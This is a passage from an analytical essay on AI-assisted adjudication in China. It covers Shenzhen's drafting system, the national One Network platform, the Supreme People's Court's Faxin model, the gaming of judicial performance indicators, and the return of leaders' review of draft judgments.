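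This has limits. No draft can supply a missing signature or change what a statute says, and in many cases only one result is defensible. An alert that compares the result with those in similar cases works just as well when the draft is well written. The system also prompts the judge to recheck points where its comparison of the documents raises a doubt. China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025) describes a case in which the system pointed out discrepancies between loan agreements. The judge, Fu Luqi, looked into them, and the dispute ended after one hearing. The authorities chose to publicize this success story, but it is believable, and here the software made a poorly founded decision less likely.

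The effect on discretion should therefore be largest in cases where the evidence is balanced and the law is open to interpretation. These are also the cases where rulers most need officials' judgment.

### The "echo of bias"

Liu and Li worry less about corrupt judges than about honest ones who are mistaken. Drawing on behavioral science, they propose that the sequence may amplify errors by reinforcing what a judge already believes. She leans toward one side, the model uses selected information to write an orderly argument for that side, and she becomes more confident. She also loses the chance to catch her mistake while writing. Liu calls this an "echo of bias" and says that as the AI gets better at writing reasons, it may more firmly entrench a bias the judge already had.

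This is still a hypothesis. Liu and Li's experiment with real judges produced what they call mixed evidence, and Liu told Yicai that the idea was more a researcher's worry than an established finding.

The answer might be mixed because other parts of the system can reduce errors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge's first view is wrong in 10 cases out of 100. When she writes the reasons herself, she notices 4 of these errors, so 6 remain. With a polished draft in front of her, she notices only a fifth of them, so 8 remain. But if the model's summary of the file also saves her from 3 of the 10 mistakes at the start, she begins with 7, notices a fifth of those, and ends with 5.6. The judgments are then slightly better than before, even though the draft still makes her miss more of her own errors. An experiment that tested only the drafting step would find harm, while one that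 compared whole cases might find none.

The two kinds of error have different consequences for Beijing. If a judge overlooks a document, an appeal court can find the mistake in the file, but if she started with a prejudice and the model supplied good arguments for it, her judgment looks right to everyone above her.

### 744 cases per judge

The courts' published figures mostly measure volume. By August 31, 2026, the system had assisted with more than 700,000 cases, up from about 600,000 reported earlier in the year, and had helped draft 678,000 documents. In 2025 Shenzhen's judges closed an average of 744 cases each, 249 more than in 2024. The 744 average was 261 above the average for Guangdong province, according to Zheng in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, a South China Morning Post article.

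An increase of 249 on a base of 495 is indeed 50%, but the base is uncertain. China Daily reported in January 2025 that Shenzhen had 1,173 judges who handled over 700,000 cases a year, or nearly 600 each. Compared with that, 744 is an increase of about a quarter. The two figures may cover different things, such as cases handled and cases closed, or different groups of judges. At 744 cases per judge, the white paper's total of 773,828 closed cases implies about 1,040 judges, some 130 fewer than China Daily reported. If "over 700,000" is roughly right for 2024 and cases were counted the same way in both totals, the courts' total output grew by at most 11%.

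Figures for the first three months after the launch raise a similar problem:

| Civil and commercial cases, July–September 2024 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Cases closed by all judges (87,000) | +31% |
| Cases closed per judge per month (from 33 to 49) | +48.5% |
| Number of judges implied by the two rows above | −12% |

The last row comes from dividing 1.31 by 1.485 to get 0.88. If the figures are comparable, about a third of the rise per judge came from spreading the cases over fewer judges. Software may have made that possible, but the number of judges can also fall because a court reassigns some or changes whom it counts.

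The timing is also odd. Liu says many Shenzhen judges resisted the system at first because learning it took a lot of effort, yet output per judge was already up by nearly half in the first quarter. Either the reluctant judges accepted it within weeks or something else was pushing them to close cases. The white paper credits AI along with changes in how the courts manage trials, more specialized teams and efforts to motivate staff, but it doesn't say how much each contributed. A court that cares enough about speed to build such a system is probably also pressing its judges in other ways, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the system's effect from the effect of that pressure. Comparing districts that got the system on different dates would have helped, but Shenzhen introduced it for civil and commercial cases across the city at once.

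Some of the gain is probably real. China Daily reports that preparing a document now takes under five minutes instead of an hour, and according to the white paper, work on a file that once took a whole day now takes tens of minutes in some cases.

The courts also report that the rate of appeals fell by 48% and the rate at which higher courts changed judgments or sent them back fell by 65%. These figures are some evidence that speed didn't ruin quality, but weaker evidence than they seem, because better-written reasons may persuade losing parties not to appeal even when the decision is wrong. Also, appeals from Shenzhen's district courts normally go to its intermediate court, which uses the same system, so a judge there may be using the model to check a draft it wrote.

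### Who uses it, and for what

Most judges who tried the system changed their minds about it and began using it often, according to Liu. A senior judge who handles complicated company cases told Liu that the AI keeps track of details he could overlook even after writing down every fact.

Judges who specialize in small-loan cases remained uninterested, because their cases seldom need complex reasoning and a tool for writing reasons saves them little work. Judges disagreed about complex cases. One thought the system wasn't much use for cases that were too simple or too complex, but some judges with long experience of company law were already using it to draft reasons in complex disputes. Both may be right about their own work, since some cases are complex because the file is long and others because the law is unsettled, and a model helps more with a long file.

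China Daily reported that judges had used the system in 95% of civil, commercial and administrative cases, but this figure doesn't show these differences because it seems to count use for any step. By March 2025, after nine months, the system had helped draft 160,000 documents. At the rate of 87,000 civil and commercial cases a quarter, the courts would have closed about 261,000 in that time. Even if each document belonged to a different case, the system helped draft documents in only about 61% of those cases.

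A vice president of one court worried that AI would make strong judges stronger, because those who are good at using it would decide cases faster and the others would fall behind. In a court that compares judges by how many cases they close, this puts pressure on slower judges to accept the AI's drafts with fewer changes.

### How much time is left for review

A judge who works 250 eight-hour days a year has roughly 2,000 hours. That is about 4 hours per case at 495 cases and about 2 hours and 40 minutes at 744, a difference of 81 minutes. If the software saves 55 minutes of drafting per case, the judge still has 26 minutes less for everything else, unless it also saves time on reading the file, which it may well do. But the white paper's claim that judges can now spend more time listening and explaining holds only if the software saves more than 81 minutes per case, and nobody has published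 figures that would show this.

The average doesn't prove that review has become nominal, because assistants do part of the work, many cases settle, and an uncontested loan case takes a fraction of the time that a company dispute does. The risk of nominal review is probably greatest in ordinary contract cases, which are complicated enough for the model to write something substantial but not important enough for the judge to study every paragraph.

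The courts could settle much of this themselves by using their logs to measure how much judges change the drafts. The Supreme People's Court seems aware of the danger. Participants in its November 2026 consultation agreed that courts must not pursue efficiency alone or rush to be first.

### If the model proposed the result first

Reversing the order would need little new technology. *JUSTICE* (2026) describes a research system for Chinese judgments that takes a description of the facts, uses statutes and precedents to form a preliminary conclusion, and then writes the full judgment. Someone still has to establish the facts, and Liu expects that to remain a human task for a long time.

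A judge in such a court would face the problems of anchoring and blame that Wu and Lin found in Shanghai. Her discretion would pass to the people who choose the model, its training data and its built-in rules. If one organization made these choices for the whole country, there would be less opportunity for local favoritism, but an error would appear in every court at once.

How such a model would decide depends on its design. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decision, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. A central court that wants uniform judgments might want this. But GPT-4o is an old model, and one experiment with an American-style appeal is weak evidence of how a model would decide a Chinese contract case. Litigants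 would also start writing their filings to persuade the model. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) studies this problem by having models argue for each party and testing how far they can sway the model that decides.

Shenzhen could borrow the first half of that setup by showing judges the best argument for each side before they decide. This would weaken the echo without suggesting who should win.

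The existing order is also less strict than it sounds. The model summarizes the facts and chooses the disputed points before the judge decides anything, and some people inside the courts worry that drafting and guidance can go beyond assistance. If the summary of the restaurant case left out the promise to return the money, a busy judge might never consider that the money was a loan. An undecided judge could also enter "loan", read the reasons, then enter "investment" and keep whichever draft convinced her more. The log would show that she chose the result before the model wrote the final draft, even though she had based her choice on the model's drafts.

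## The national court network and the Supreme People's Court's own model

The Supreme People's Court has begun building functions of Shenzhen's drafting system into One Network, its unified national platform for handling cases and office work. Most of the tools described so far belonged to a city or province and sent their alerts to people there. One Network could send much more of that information straight to Beijing, and a language model running on it could give judges nationwide the same advice.

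### From local systems to One Network

The Supreme People's Court wanted central planning from the start. In its technology plan for 2013–2017, it reserved the planning of new information systems for itself but let courts develop their own applications if these met national standards. Papagianneas recounts that large cities went ahead while many lower courts fell behind. Two provincial high courts that piloted "e-courts" built very different systems. Jilin moved as much court work as possible online, for every kind of case. Zhejiang worked with the e-commerce company Alibaba on a system that handled only disputes over purchases on Alibaba's shopping sites. Some courts accumulated several platforms that didn't work together.

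This approach let the central authorities try many ideas at once and shielded them from criticism if the public disliked one. But it also produced systems with different technical standards, which were expensive to join up later.

In February 2025 the Party leadership called for all courts to work on a single system. In an annex to its March 2026 work report, the Supreme People's Court acknowledged that the old platforms were not connected, did not share data and hindered uniform management. The court tested the new system, One Network, in some regions and then began a national trial run. In an October 2026 notice, the court and the National Archives Administration told all courts to handle cases entirely online through One Network and to keep only electronic files. They plan joint inspections.

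Local courts are still building their own systems. Shanghai's tender for the second phase of its "digital court" allows a year for the work and covers all three levels of the city's courts. One Network will be less unified than its name suggests if Shanghai's judges get their daily prompts from the city's own software, though the two systems may be compatible.

### What Beijing can see

One Network combines filing, mediation, trial, enforcement and petitions on one platform. According to the work report's annex, the Supreme People's Court can collect trial data from the whole country in real time and turn it into charts with one click. The platform also links case records to the management of court staff. *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (Zhu and Finder, 2026) describes the platform as an initiative of the court's president, Zhang Jun, that enables "full-process" supervision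 of each case.

A national record can expose patterns that a local system would miss. If a lender uses the same forged contract to bring 40 lawsuits in each of ten provinces, the cases may look like ordinary loan disputes in each province, but the national platform can show that all 400 rely on the same contract. The annex lists this kind of check among the benefits. Direct collection also makes it harder for a court president to keep bad news from Beijing, since the data no longer has to pass through the courts in between. In the compliance model from earlier, the probability of detection rises and the local official has less control over it. How much less depends on who sets the warning thresholds, which the work report doesn't mention, and on the local staff who still enter much of the data.

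The Supreme People's Court could not follow up many warnings itself. Chinese courts dealt with about 37.5 million trial and enforcement cases in 2025. If One Network flagged 1% of them, the court would receive about 375,000 warnings a year, or 1,500 every working day. By comparison, it closed about 32,000 cases of its own. Nearly all of the warnings would have to go back to high courts and local court leaders, the officials Beijing is trying to bypass.

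According to the court's account of a July 2026 meeting on national case data, its leaders noticed that cases were piling up in certain primary courts and that a few courts were neglecting their duties in the local centers for resolving disputes. They discussed how to press the lower courts to improve. The court does monitor lower courts this way, but it was looking at totals and trends. None of the published remarks concerned a court leader interfering in a case, though the court might not publicize such a discussion.

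The evidence that One Network improves judging is thin. In eight regions that had used it for more than six months, including Zhejiang, Henan and Tibet, the rates of appeals and retrial requests were lower than the national average, but they may have been lower before, too. The annex also reports that in Hunan, the share of first-instance civil cases filed online rose by 15 percentage points after the trial began. That is a before-and-after comparison, but of how people file cases rather than how judges decide them.

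### From "every working judge" to 23 courts

In 2022 Xu Jianfeng, who ran the Supreme People's Court's information center, wrote that the smart court system "now connects to the desk of every working judge". Chen reported this in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, along with official claims that AI had a role in every verdict and had cut judges' average workload by more than a third. Four years later, the Supreme People's Court was trying out AI-assisted adjudication in 23 intermediate and primary courts in 11 provinces, according to *Shenzhen Builds the World's First AI-Assisted Trial System* (2026), a post by the Guizhou broadcaster Baixing Guanzhu. The trial covered roughly 0.7% of China's approximately 3,500 courts. Wider pilots and a gradual national rollout will follow, according to the post.

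Both statements can be true because they describe different systems. The 2022 system searched for similar cases, recommended laws and drafted some documents. The 2026 trial uses a language model that processes the case file and helps write the reasons. Anyone who took the 2022 claim to mean that AI was helping to decide cases all over China was misled.

Adoption percentages cause the same confusion. Sprick's *AI for China's Courts* cites a 2023 report in which 97% of Chinese courts used software that suggests similar cases, 98% used generative AI and 91% used smart sentencing tools. These are percentages of courts, and a court that has installed a tool may count as using it even if hardly anyone there opens it. If 98% of courts had a tool, and a fifth of their judges used it in one case out of ten, it would play a part in about 2% of cases.

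The 98% figure for generative AI is hard to believe if it refers to language models, since Shenzhen launched its system only in June 2024 and presented it as a national first. The figure may include older software that fills in document templates.

Where figures exist for both the availability and the use of online court services, they can differ widely. In 2020, 98% of Chinese courts had websites for litigants, but people filed only 54% of first-instance lawsuits online, according to Xinhua's *Chinese courts accept online filing of 10.8 mln cases in 2020* (2021).

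Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen, provides a more recent example. Its courts had electronic case files, but judges still used paper ones to hold hearings, study evidence and write judgments. A June 2026 article in the People's Court Daily, the courts' own newspaper, attributes this partly to decades of habit. It also acknowledges that the electronic files were often unreliable. Documents were missing from online filings, and papers that arrived later went to several different offices. Judges who couldn't trust the electronic files had good reason to use paper, and an AI model that reads only the electronic files won't see the missing documents.

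Guangdong's high court solved much of this administratively. It required all documents to go through each court's filing office, had its own leaders switch from paper first, and checked courts against a standard with 28 procedural points. Guangdong is one of China's richest provinces and handles nearly a tenth of the country's cases. If its judges were still working from paper this recently, outsiders can't have learned much about how judges worked from the 2022 claim about every judge's desk.

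Poorer regions may take longer to adopt AI. Liu, the law professor who has followed Shenzhen's system, told Yicai that some courts in central and western China have lighter caseloads and weaker equipment. He thinks it is an open question whether AI would be worth the computing costs there.

### The Faxin model

The Supreme People's Court introduced its own language model, the Faxin Legal Foundation LLM, in November 2024. The name comes from Faxin, a legal research platform that the court launched in 2016 and later developed to push similar cases and relevant statutes into judges' case-handling software. Sprick lists four sources of training data:

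| Source | Contents | Who shapes it |
|---|---|---|
| China Judgments Online | Almost 160 million judgments | Judges all over the country, who wrote them |
| People's Court Case Database | More than 5,300 edited cases | The Supreme People's Court, which approves each case |
| Faxin | Laws, regulations, cases and academic writing | The Supreme People's Court's publishing arm and the original authors |
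| Court answers service | About 890,000 answers to judges' questions on applying the law | Court staff who answer the questions |

In 2023 the Supreme People's Court set up the answers service, an internal website that gives judges a national alternative to asking the appeal court about points of law. According to the March 2026 work report, judges had submitted about 920,000 questions. The court uses frequent questions to decide what new rules to write. It has published only 165 answers, so a model trained on the service's answers will reflect a good deal of guidance that defendants and their lawyers have never seen.

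An electronic publishing division of the People's Court Press manages the Faxin model. A laboratory at Tsinghua University developed it with ModelBest, a company with roots in the university. ModelBest's investors include Huawei, the city governments of Beijing and Shenzhen, and the state-owned liquor company Kweichow Moutai. Sprick traces the underlying technology to Alibaba's Qwen model. So the Supreme People's Court controls much of the legal text but relies for engineering on companies with other customers and owners. Chen quotes a Chinese law professor who warned in 2022 about technology companies and capital eroding judicial power.

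The model also has to meet political requirements. In 2022, the Supreme People's Court required the development and use of judicial AI to uphold the "Socialist Core Values", an official list of national values. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require the same of its output. A standards committee turned these general requirements into technical checks on training data and output. Faxin's marketing material promises a "correct political orientation", but Sprick points out that it is unclear how anyone tested the model for this.

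These requirements may make no difference in a dispute over an unpaid loan. They are more likely to matter when residents challenge a demolition or workers sue after a protest, because the model's summary has to describe what happened. It might call the protest a disturbance or a wage dispute, and that choice could affect how a judge who reads the summary first sees the case. Nobody has published an example of Faxin doing this.

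There are also no public test results for Faxin's legal ability. LawBench, a set of tests for Chinese legal AI led by a laboratory at Nanjing University, has covered other models. Sprick gives no scores, but reports that those models were remarkably good at predicting criminal sentences and calculating the sums involved in crimes. They were much worse at citing the right article of law or applying it accurately. Models with these strengths and weaknesses are better suited to deviation alerts, which only need a number, than to writing legal reasons.

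LawBench first appeared in 2023, so its early results are a poor guide to current models. Retrieval like that in Shenzhen's system also prevents many citation errors, so a useful test of Faxin would focus on whether it chooses the article of law that fits the dispute.

In one LawBench question, taken from the state judicial exam, the model must pick the phrase that is not part of the "socialist rule of law". The correct answer is "openness and fairness". The question mainly tests whether the model has memorized an official list of slogans, so it is little evidence of how the model would treat an actual defendant, even though the answer sounds damning.

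### Steering without an order

The Supreme People's Court often guides judges by example before it writes a rule. In September 2026 it issued opinions on lawsuits involving AI, but left some questions open, including whether AI-generated work can have copyright. According to the People's Court Daily, the drafters said they would guide lower courts on these questions through reference cases and the answers service, and write firmer rules once courts had more experience. Judges who looked for help would find the answer the court preferred, though none would receive an order.

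A language model could make this guidance much harder to miss, because the judge wouldn't have to look for it. Its developers can influence its drafts by choosing the texts it learns from, the cases it retrieves first, and what it does when its sources conflict. Trainers also rate sample answers, and the model learns to write more like the ones they rated highly.

In an invented example, courts disagree about whether delivery riders are employees. Out of 1,000 such cases a year, the riders win 600. The Supreme People's Court then adds to its database two edited cases in which the rider lost, and the developers set the model to retrieve database cases first. The model's summaries then begin with the company's best arguments. If this persuades judges to rule for the company in a quarter of the cases that riders would otherwise have won, riders win only 450. The model has changed 150 results,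 but each file records the ruling as the judge's own decision.

An official who phones a judge leaves at least one witness. A change to the model may leave none, because the judge may not know about it and the developers may have thought they were only improving the search. The two cases in the database are public, so a lawyer could argue against them, but the retrieval setting probably isn't public.

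A change to the model affects every similar case, so leaders who want an exception, whether to help the mayor's friend or to deal with one dangerous protest, will still need a person to make it. This limitation is an advantage if Beijing's main aim is to stop local favoritism.

The training data may also work against central control. China Judgments Online contains about 30,000 judgments for every case in the curated database. Unless the developers give the curated cases a lot of extra weight, the model will mostly learn what local judges have done, including any habit of favoring local firms.

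It is also unclear how much judges use Faxin in their work. In its account of its November 2026 consultation, the Supreme People's Court describes a model that was trained on laws, judicial interpretations and large numbers of cases, and is in trial use on One Network. The court says it holds the model's intellectual property but doesn't name the model, and One Network has also taken in functions from Shenzhen's system. No published evidence shows that either Faxin or Shenzhen's system has changed how judges rule on a disputed question. The trial would make this fairly easy to study, because researchers could compare rulings in the 23 courts before and after an update with rulings in similar courts that don't have the system.

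### A limit on AI, or someone to blame

The Supreme People's Court set the formal limits on judicial AI in December 2022, in opinions stating that AI may not replace judges however far technology advances. Judges must make the decisions and bear the responsibility, and AI's output may serve only as a reference. The March 2026 work report repeated that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

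In November 2026 the court held two meetings on draft rules for AI-assisted adjudication. Legislators, scholars, lawyers and officials from other central bodies attended. They agreed that judges must lead, with technology assisting them, and that court leaders must carry out their duty to supervise. Some participants asked for a separate chapter on prohibited uses, or for ethical tests before a system is used. Others wanted the court to hear from more front-line judges. No final version had appeared by early December.

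China's courts may have decided to keep AI out of the judge's role. The slow pace supports this reading, since the national trial covered only 23 courts almost two years after Shenzhen's launch, and the participants in November warned against rushing. The courts could not have kept AI out by doing nothing, because Liu says many judges in China and abroad already use commercial models such as DeepSeek and ChatGPT privately, and an official model on a closed network is easier to control than those.

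A more cynical reading is that the rules keep a human there to take the blame. A judge with a Shenzhen caseload is solely responsible even for AI-written paragraphs she had little time to check. This also suits the authorities, because lifelong responsibility can't deter software and because few people trust it in court. In a survey that Yicai cites, fewer than a fifth of Chinese internet users were willing to trust language models in the justice system.

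Both readings are probably partly right. The ban on replacing judges looks sincere, because Party leaders and the Supreme People's Court want someone who can be disciplined when a case goes wrong. But the ban does little to stop AI from being used to steer judges. The 2022 opinions let judges use AI's output as a reference and let their superiors use it to supervise and manage trials. An AI-assisted judgment signed only by the judge could therefore also reflect the views of a court leader and the people who built the model.

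The final rules could strengthen the limit by adopting safeguards like those suggested for Shanghai and Shenzhen, such as having judges reach a provisional decision before they see any AI analysis. The court's account of the November meetings doesn't mention such measures. If the rules only repeat that judges are responsible, the cynical reading will seem more plausible.

### Fewer judgments for the public

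Outsiders can check some of this for themselves if they can read the judgments. China Judgments Online opened in 2013, and for several years courts put more and more of their decisions on it. The numbers then fell sharply, according to figures that Yicai collected:

| Year | Judgments published online |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.2 million |
| 2021 | 14.9 million |
| 2022 | 10.4 million |
| 2023 | 5.0 million |
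| 2024 | 9.7 million |
| 2025 | 11.0 million |

The 2025 figure is more than twice the 2023 figure but 43% below the 2020 one. A smaller caseload doesn't explain the drop since 2020. Xinhua's figures imply about 20 million first-instance lawsuits in 2020, and the work report gives 21.7 million first-instance cases for 2025, although courts changed some of their counting rules in between.

Courts have also removed older judgments. Papagianneas cites research by Luo and Kellogg, who found that courts had taken down many criminal and administrative cases, often sensitive ones. Users must now register with a phone number, and a search shows only the first 600 results.

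Court staff gained access to more judgments while public access was shrinking. In 2023 the Supreme People's Court announced a national judgments database, which began operating in January 2024. Only court staff can search it, through the courts' internal network.

The central authorities may have lost little from this. Papagianneas draws on work by Ahl and Sprick to argue that publishing judgments had always served internal oversight at least as much as public scrutiny, because it let higher courts see how lower courts reasoned. An internal database allows the same oversight without public embarrassment. It could also give the court's AI more complete training data than the public website does.

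But higher courts look for different mistakes than outsiders do. A higher court reading the internal database may notice that a judgment departs from the usual result, while a labor lawyer is more likely to notice that the usual result is wrong, or that riders began losing more often after a software update. Liu wants courts to publish all their judgments online. Until they do, even 11 million published judgments a year may not be enough to detect such a change, because nobody outside the courts can tell how the published cases differ from the missing ones.

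## Performance scores for judges and the return of review by superiors

The totals and trends that the Supreme People's Court watches from Beijing also serve as performance scores. Chinese courts have appraised their judges since the late 1990s, and China Justice Observer's *Performance Appraisal* (2019) reports that the system is nicknamed both a "baton" that directs judges and an "examination table" that measures them. The Supreme People's Court adopted a national set of indicators in 2011, after a three-year trial. It tested a new set in 2023 and put it into force in 2024.

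Much of what follows comes from Fan Chuanming, who interviewed court presidents, division chiefs and heads of court management offices between October 2023 and July 2024. The interviewees run the scoring system, which makes their complaints about it more credible, but the interviews can't show how common each practice is.

### From a court's target to a judge's bonus

The 2024 set has 26 indicators. They include the share of cases closed within the legal time limit, the average time to close a case, the share of cases pending for more than 12 months, and the number of cases closed per judge. Another is the case-to-procedure ratio, the average number of proceedings it takes to settle a dispute. If 100 disputes lead to 100 first trials, 25 appeals, 5 retrial proceedings and 12 enforcement cases, the ratio is 1.42. The Supreme People's Court wants a low number because people want a court to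 settle their dispute once and for all. It set the acceptable range for 2024 at 1.41 to 1.54.

One primary court that Fan studied aimed for 1.42 in 2023. Its management office converted this into three targets for each judge: more losing parties should accept the judgment without appealing, more should comply voluntarily, and fewer should apply for a retrial. A judge who missed the targets lost points at the end of the year and could not win awards. Judges can improve these results by explaining their decisions well, but the results also depend on how stubborn the losing party is and whether that party has any money.

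Courts once compiled such figures from handwritten ledgers and statistical returns, according to Li Lin and Tian He's *Development Report on the Informatization of Chinese Courts* (2017). Case platforms now collect the data in the course of ordinary work. One court's platform shows scores for the whole court and for each division, team and judge, and uses color to mark those who have fallen short.

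Data that is easy to collect can also make scores fairer. Lin Xinbo, Zhang Xin and Cheng Jinhua (2023), in *The "Trial Process–Element" Method of Measuring Caseload*, added up the time judges at a Shanghai intermediate court spent on each step of a case. A court can use such measurements to give complicated cases more weight, so judges lose less by taking them.

The rewards for judges are small. The head of one management office told Fan that a judge who did well earned about 1,000 yuan a year more than one who did badly, and that judges often took turns receiving honors. Court presidents have more at stake because their promotions depend closely on their courts' figures. Fan's companion article on court leaders describes how they divide up the court's targets and use their supervision of cases to pass the pressure down.

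### Better scores without better judging

Courts have long refused cases near the end of the year, which raises their closing rates. A court that accepts 1,000 cases and closes 900 has a closing rate of 90%. If it turns away 50 December filings that it could not have closed in time, the rate rises to 900/950, or 94.7%, without any extra work. Asking parties to withdraw and file again in January, as judges described to Xin He, has the same effect, and in either case Beijing doesn't learn how many people had to wait.

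The Supreme People's Court condemned the practice in December 2014 after doing its own fieldwork, as Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court overhauls judicial performance indicators* reported at the time. Its next reform plan again told courts to stop manipulating when they accept and close cases. Fan writes that such bans have not ended it. One interviewee said that local courts had produced the good figures for early 2024 by controlling filings in various ways. At its meeting on those figures, the Supreme People's Court welcomed a marked slowdown in the growth of new cases. If courts achieved part of that slowdown by refusing lawsuits, Beijing was assuming that some disputes had been resolved when courts had only refused to hear them.

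Settlements improve several scores because they save time and usually rule out an appeal. Chan (2016), in *An uphill battle*, found that judges firmly believed they had to close the case and truly end the dispute, a political principle rather than a legal one. The Supreme People's Court still encourages settlement, and in December 2024 it issued guidance promoting mediation (Supreme People's Court Monitor, *Supreme People's Court Developments, December 2024-January 2025*, 2025). Many parties no doubt prefer to settle. But if a worker gives up half her wages because the judge warned her that a trial would take a year, the platform records only that she agreed to settle.

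Courts also inflate their caseloads. Gu Peidong, a law professor at Sichuan University, describes courts that complain of too many cases while splitting lawsuits they should or could hear together. He calls this the pursuit of "judicial GDP". If 30 homebuyers sue a developer over the same delay, separate judgments give the court 30 closed cases instead of one. Splitting could also lower the case-to-procedure ratio, if the statistics treat each part as a separate dispute. A court with 100 disputes and 160 proceedings has a ratio of 1.60, which is outside the acceptable range. If it splits a few disputes to create 20 extra cases that nobody appeals, the ratio falls to 180/120, or 1.50. Officials in Beijing then see a busier and apparently better court, but can't tell how much of the increase comes from new disputes.

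As described earlier, judges can avoid reversals by consulting the appeal court informally before they rule. This keeps the reversal rate low and hides disagreements between courts. The Supreme People's Court needs to know about these disagreements because they show where the law is unclear and a new rule would help.

Fan draws on earlier research for several ways around the time limits:

- Judges start a case under the simplified procedure and convert it to the ordinary one later.
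- Judges ask parties to sign a consent to mediation when they file, so that the court can later subtract mediation time from the total.
- Judges subtract more time for other pauses than the rules allow.
- Court presidents and higher courts relax the conditions for granting extensions.

The official statistics then show the court meeting its deadlines, even though the parties wait longer than the law was meant to allow. Some courts instead set deadlines shorter than the legal limit, such as two thirds of it in ordinary cases. A judge then has four months instead of six, even if the evidence isn't ready.

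Speed targets have also undermined the supervision of sensitive cases. According to research that Fan cites, some judges did not report Four Types cases to their leaders because supervision would slow them down and hurt the judges' closing rates. So the scores discouraged judges from passing on the information that the Yibin and Jiangxi platforms were supposed to reveal.

Better software could catch some of this. A national platform could match a case withdrawn in December with one filed in January by the same parties over the same contract. It would be less likely to catch a clerk who tells a litigant at the counter to come back after the new year, since the litigant may never appear in the data. A provincial high court that found such patterns would also expose courts whose results count toward its own.

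### Rankings that come back

In its 2014 decision, the Supreme People's Court condemned refusals, abolished performance rankings and turned most targets into reference data. The national composite quality index had risen from 82.92 in 2007 to 87.26 in 2010, while the court was promoting its first national indicators. Part of that rise may have reflected real improvement, but the court later judged the rankings harmful enough to abolish.

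The change didn't last. A judge on the research staff of the Supreme People's Court soon pointed out that some lower-court leaders were still pressing judges to work overtime to close cases. Fan found that courts had gone back to competing over data and rankings.

The 2023 revision was part of a campaign to "modernize" court management. Susan Finder recalls in *Supreme People's Court's Top Keywords in 2023 and Their Impact in 2024* (Supreme People's Court Monitor, 2024) that when she raised the revision with a well-known scholar of China's courts, he replied with a link to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In many cases, the new indicators replace the old weights with acceptable ranges, which should in principle weaken the incentive to keep pushing a number further. But Fan points out that average closing times and cases per judge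 still encourage courts to compete.

In July 2024 the Supreme People's Court announced that 23 of the 26 indicators had improved from a year earlier. For all 20 indicators with ranges, the national average was within the range. Fan suggests that courts may have learned what good judging looks like and improved, or they may have learned which numbers to improve. An older indicator shows that such gains can be misleading. The 2011 set rewarded courts for including lay assessors, members of the public who sit with judges, in first-instance cases. The share of cases with assessors then rose across the country, but this didn't show whether the assessors took any real part in the decisions.

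Xinhua's *Chinese courts see significant progress in case backlog reduction in 2024* (2025) reports that the number of cases pending for more than a year fell by over a third in 2024. Courts probably did a lot of real work to achieve a fall that large. But the fall would be larger than the real improvement if some courts persuaded parties to withdraw old cases and refile them, because a refiled case gets a new start date.

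China's prosecutors went further in cutting back their own indicators. In January 2024 the top prosecutors' office cut a revised set, introduced in March 2023, from 46 indicators to 38 so that prosecutors would not be "trapped by data", according to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's *SPP streamlines case quality evaluation indicators for procuratorial organs* (2024). By November it had abandoned the whole set and stopped circulating rankings. The official reason, Liu Shuo (2024) reports for Xinhua, was that some offices cared more about attractive data and high rankings than about handling cases well, and that improper assessment was an important cause. The prosecutors kept the data for analysis, but their leaders had evidently concluded that rewarding people for the numbers made them less useful.

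### Leaders read the drafts again

While the Supreme People's Court was revising its indicators in 2023, it also revived an older method of control. That September its president, Zhang Jun, unveiled the review system, called *yuehe* in Chinese (roughly "read and check"). Court leaders read certain draft judgments before the court issues them. They check the procedure, the reasoning, the application of the law, consistency with other cases and whether the order is practical to enforce. They also consider whether the judgment combines good legal, social and political effects.

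Leaders' supervision under the responsibility reform focused on the Four Types of Cases. Review reaches much further. Some drafts must go to a leader because of the type of case, the judge handling it or the level of the court, and courts pick others at random. Fan describes how the courts of one city divided the work:

| Reviewer | Drafts to review |
|---|---|
| Division chief or an authorized deputy | Cases outside the Four Types, including a random sample of at least 10% of eligible cases and any that judges submit themselves |
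| Vice president | Four Types cases, difficult cases, disagreements about the law, and cases that a higher court sent back after the division chief had reviewed them |
| President | Cases with a major impact on the city or the country, and cases that a higher court sent back after a vice president had reviewed them |

Zhang insists that review differs from the old approval system, and recorded a video to explain how. A leader who disagrees with a draft can ask the judges to reconsider or refer it for collective discussion, as in the Four Types of Cases. But Fan notes that the court can't print a judgment selected for review until a leader has agreed to it, which partly restores the old sign-off. The leader also controls referral to the adjudication committee, whose decision binds the judges. A judge who knows this may change the draft before it reaches the committee.

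A division chief who reviews a 10% sample of draft judgments would probably only skim some of them. Shenzhen's judges closed an average of 744 cases each in 2025, and at that rate a division of ten judges would close 7,440 a year. If all of those cases were eligible for review and ended in a judgment, the chief would have about three drafts to read every working day, on top of the chief's own cases and meetings.

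### Responsibility without the decision

The responsibility reform was meant to let judges decide their own cases and make them answer for those decisions. Fan argues that the new management system makes judges more accountable but gives them less power to decide. Judges face supervision before, during and after a case, and leaders step in when it raises a new legal question or might change how courts apply the law.

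Judges respond by shifting the blame upward where they can. A panel may send a case to the adjudication committee mainly because a collective decision is safer. One study that Fan cites calls such discussions a "black hole" for responsibility. Judges can also voluntarily submit a draft judgment for review. A leader who approves it shares responsibility for the decision, even though only the judges sign the judgment.

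Fan also objects that review gives influence to people who weren't at the trial, although judges are supposed to decide cases on what they hear in court. This happens most in difficult cases, where hearing the witnesses matters most. Fan further doubts that review produces the right kind of consistency. Similar cases should have similar results because the same legal principles apply to them. If leaders enforce consistency to carry out current policy, the results can change whenever the policy does.

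But Fan accepts that leaders should examine the draft in cases involving social stability, diplomacy, or ethnic or religious policy, because the court as a whole has to answer to outside authorities. For simple cases, Fan would limit management to helping judges, and would stop counting reversals against them in hard cases, since competent judges can reasonably disagree.

### Why software was not enough

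Before review by superiors returned, China Justice Observer reported that the Supreme People's Court wanted an AI system, rather than people, to judge whether drafts met the standards set by similar cases. By 2023 courts had spent years building platforms and alerts, but officials justified review by saying that judges still had too much freedom and that leaders had lost their authority in practice. They described leaders as unwilling, afraid or unable to supervise.

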